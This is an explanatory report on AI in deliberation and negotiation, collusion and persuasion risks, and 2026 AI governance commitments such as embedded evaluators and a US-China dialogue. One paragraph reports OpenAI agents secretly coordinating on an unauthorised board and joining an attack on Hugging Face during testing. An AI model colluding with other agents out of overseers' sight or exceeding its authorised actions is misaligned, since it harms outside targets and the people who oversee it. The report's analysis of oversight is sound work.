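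AI can also help officials read more public comments. *Realizing the Potential Gains of AI-Enabled Deliberative Democracy* (Weinberg, 2026) reports that AI helped the city of Fort Collins, Colorado, deal with more than 4,000 long responses about a disputed land-use question. Weinberg warns that AI summaries tend to make people sound more united than they are. If 200 of 10,000 comments about a transport plan describe harm to one immigrant neighbourhood, a summary might reduce them to "community impact" or leave them out, and the residents would have no easy way to find out. He wants public bodies to show people how the software classified their comments and let them correct mistakes.

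Faster reading and writing saves only part of the time deliberation takes. *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026) describes a consultation on how to allocate donated kidneys in the United States. It produced a rule that doctors and patients widely praised, but it took 20 years. An AI mediator can write a group statement in seconds, but *Habermolt* (2026) points out that participants still have to read it, respond and come back for the next round. It proposes letting AI representatives deliberate for them.

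### When AI agents bargain for people

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes how the company let AI agents trade its employees' belongings in December 2025. Claude interviewed 69 volunteers about what they wanted to buy and sell, and gave each of them an agent with $100 to spend. Nobody could intervene once trading began. The agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000, including one in which an agent bought a man the same snowboard he already owned. The employees then exchanged the goods.

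The company also ran three other versions of the market that did not count. In two of the four versions, each person had an even chance of getting Claude Opus 4.5, the company's best model at the time, or the weaker Claude Haiku 4.5. For the same item, Opus earned $2.68 more as a seller and paid $2.45 less as a buyer, which are large differences given the median price of $12.

The people with weaker agents did not notice their disadvantage, and rated their deals as fair as people with the stronger model rated theirs. Of the 28 people who had each model once, 17 preferred their results with Opus and 11 preferred their results with Haiku, a difference that could easily be chance. If citizens had AI delegates in a parliament, as some supporters of handover propose, those with worse delegates might lose out for years without knowing it.

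However, a stronger model doesn't always win. In *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, Liang and Xu (2026) ran 9,840 negotiations among nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba. A buyer and a seller had to agree on a quantity and a payment, and only the buyer knew how much demand there was. The agents reached a deal 98.9 per cent of the time and captured 95.4 per cent of the possible gains. But they took about three rounds of offers, compared with a theoretical ideal of 1.25. If waiting reduced the value of a deal as much as the researchers assumed, the delay wasted 21 to 34 per cent of the gains.

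The weakest models accepted contracts that lost money for one side in 19.2 per cent of negotiations, while the best ones never did. Among OpenAI's models, the stronger one also got a larger share of the gains. But when the best models from different companies negotiated, Alibaba's got only 27 per cent of the gains when selling. Overall, a model's developer was a more reliable predictor of its share of the gains than its ability was.

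Earlier tests found other weaknesses. *LLM Rationalis?* (2025) reports that AI negotiators mostly ignored their bargaining power, so even sellers in a weak position began with extremely high demands. In *The Automated but Risky Game* (2025), larger versions of Alibaba's Qwen models got better deals, but the seller's model mattered more than the buyer's. All these experiments involved prices and payments, which are much simpler to negotiate than a constitution or an arms treaty.

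### Collusion, threats and persuasion

Tools that help people cooperate can also help them do so at others' expense. Companies already use software to set prices, and this can weaken competition even if they make no agreement. Stephanie Assad and colleagues found that in German markets with only two petrol stations, profit margins rose only if both stations had apparently adopted pricing software.

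AI agents can also work together in ways their developers did not intend. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face during a test of their hacking skills. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (2026), by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI, found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep apart, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board, and that about 700 had joined the attack. If similar agents negotiated for rival companies or states, they might cooperate against the people they represented.

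If an AI intermediary keeps every conversation secret, people can use it to fix prices or plan a coup with less risk of detection. If it reports suspicious conversations, whoever receives the reports gains a powerful means of surveillance. Forethought has no settled answer to this dilemma, though it expects open forms of facilitation to be safer.

Tools that make promises believable can also make threats believable. Suppose two states dispute a canal worth 10 points and would normally share it, getting 5 each. One state could install an automated weapon that will attack unless the other gives up the whole canal, and let an AI auditor confirm that nobody can switch the weapon off. The other state would then do better to give way. But if both install such weapons at the same time, they fight and lose 20 points each.

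Let p be the probability that the rival makes this threat. A state that makes the threat can expect 10(1 − p) − 20p points, and one that doesn't can expect 5(1 − p). These are equal when p is 0.2, so if each state makes the threat one time in five, neither can do better by changing its behaviour. They then fight in 4 per cent of disputes, and each gets 4 points on average instead of the 5 it would get if neither could make such threats.

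There is little experimental evidence on coercive threats, but Liang and Xu tested a mild form of commitment. They told both sides how patient each agent was supposed to be, and these settings explained 90 per cent of the variation in how the agents divided the gains. A company could therefore get better terms by choosing how patient its agent appeared, even if delay harmed the company just as much as before.

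AI can also change what people want from a deal. Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) found in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* that AI was more persuasive than debating champions and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations. A mediator this persuasive could steer a group towards its operator's preferred outcome. Tessler and colleagues checked for this in their virtual assembly and found no evidence that slanted statements caused the changes in opinion. But they had trained the Habermas Machine to win the approval of all participants. Someone else could train a similar system to win support for a particular policy, and participants might not notice.

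### Agreements on AI itself in 2026

In autumn 2026, AI companies and governments made several promises about AI itself, all of which depended on human evaluators or officials to carry them out.

| Initiative | Who promised what | How others can check | Position by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| *We Must Pace the Frontier*, 12 September | Anthropic, to admit outside evaluators | No check on the pace of development | OpenAI had promised to admit evaluators too, but developers had no common limit |
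| Embedded evaluators | Anthropic and OpenAI, to give outsiders access | Evaluators' published reports | METR had started at Anthropic, and OpenAI had signed four assessors |
| White House accord, 29 September | Six companies, to adopt internal controls and outside auditing | Auditors, but no legal enforcement | Anthropic and OpenAI had chosen evaluators |
| US–China dialogue, September | Both governments, to hold talks and report serious incidents | No inspections in the announced plans | The governments had planned further talks in Shenzhen for November |

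#### Pacing and embedded evaluators

Dario Amodei's essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* called for independent evaluators inside AI companies, industry coordination on the pace of progress, and global cooperation. Anthropic could admit evaluators without anyone else's consent. Coordinating the pace is harder, because a company that slows down alone may fall behind. On 30 November Altman and Brockman were still only proposing that developers agree on a limit. Such an agreement could also be hard to tell from a cartel, because companies might jointly delay better products to protect their profits.

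Human evaluators embedded in a company do much of what Forethought's AI auditor would do, studying confidential information and publishing their conclusions. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a team from METR had begun to receive employee-like access. According to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, the six evaluators have office space and can use internal systems, but they can't see customer data, legally privileged information or the model's architecture. Anthropic can't veto their findings, but it can insist on narrow redactions. METR may challenge these publicly without revealing the redacted material.

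These terms are stronger than those for Anthropic's other evaluators. SecureBio, for example, reviewed one chapter of a risk report and needed Anthropic's approval to publish. Anthropic and OpenAI had earlier sought significant control over what outside reviewers could publish, and both companies still choose their own reviewers. A company could therefore replace a critical evaluator with a more sympathetic one, although the public would probably notice.

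OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors on 16 November. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that the agreements fall short of Altman's September promise to match Anthropic's employee-level access. OpenAI presented the agreements as fulfilling its commitments under the White House accord and did not mention Altman's promise.

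The amount of access matters because problems can arise long before a model is ready for release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing the finished model could not have caught the problem behind the Hugging Face attack. Apollo had an interest in saying so because it was preparing to become an embedded evaluator, but the attack did happen during OpenAI's own testing.

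#### The White House accord

Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed an accord with President Trump to police their own AI development. It covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). The accord is voluntary and has no legal force, so a company that broke it would mainly risk its reputation and its relations with the government. Its requirement for outside auditors also seems loose, since both METR's access at Anthropic and OpenAI's more limited agreements could count towards it.

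#### Talks between the United States and China

Chinese and American officials discussed AI during trade talks in September, and Trump and Xi Jinping then agreed at the White House to hold regular discussions. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, reports that the dialogue was due to meet by November. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that the American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, spoke on 10 November about the next summit in Shenzhen and said he expected the two countries to share methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping people in command of the technology. They had also agreed to set up a direct channel to alert each other to serious incidents.

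Nothing Bessent described would limit what either country builds. In September Trump had said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve America's lead. The alert channel could still stop one government from mistaking an accident for an attack, much as Washington and Moscow hoped their 1963 hotline would. But each government would decide which of its incidents to report, and the other would have no reliable way to find out about the rest.
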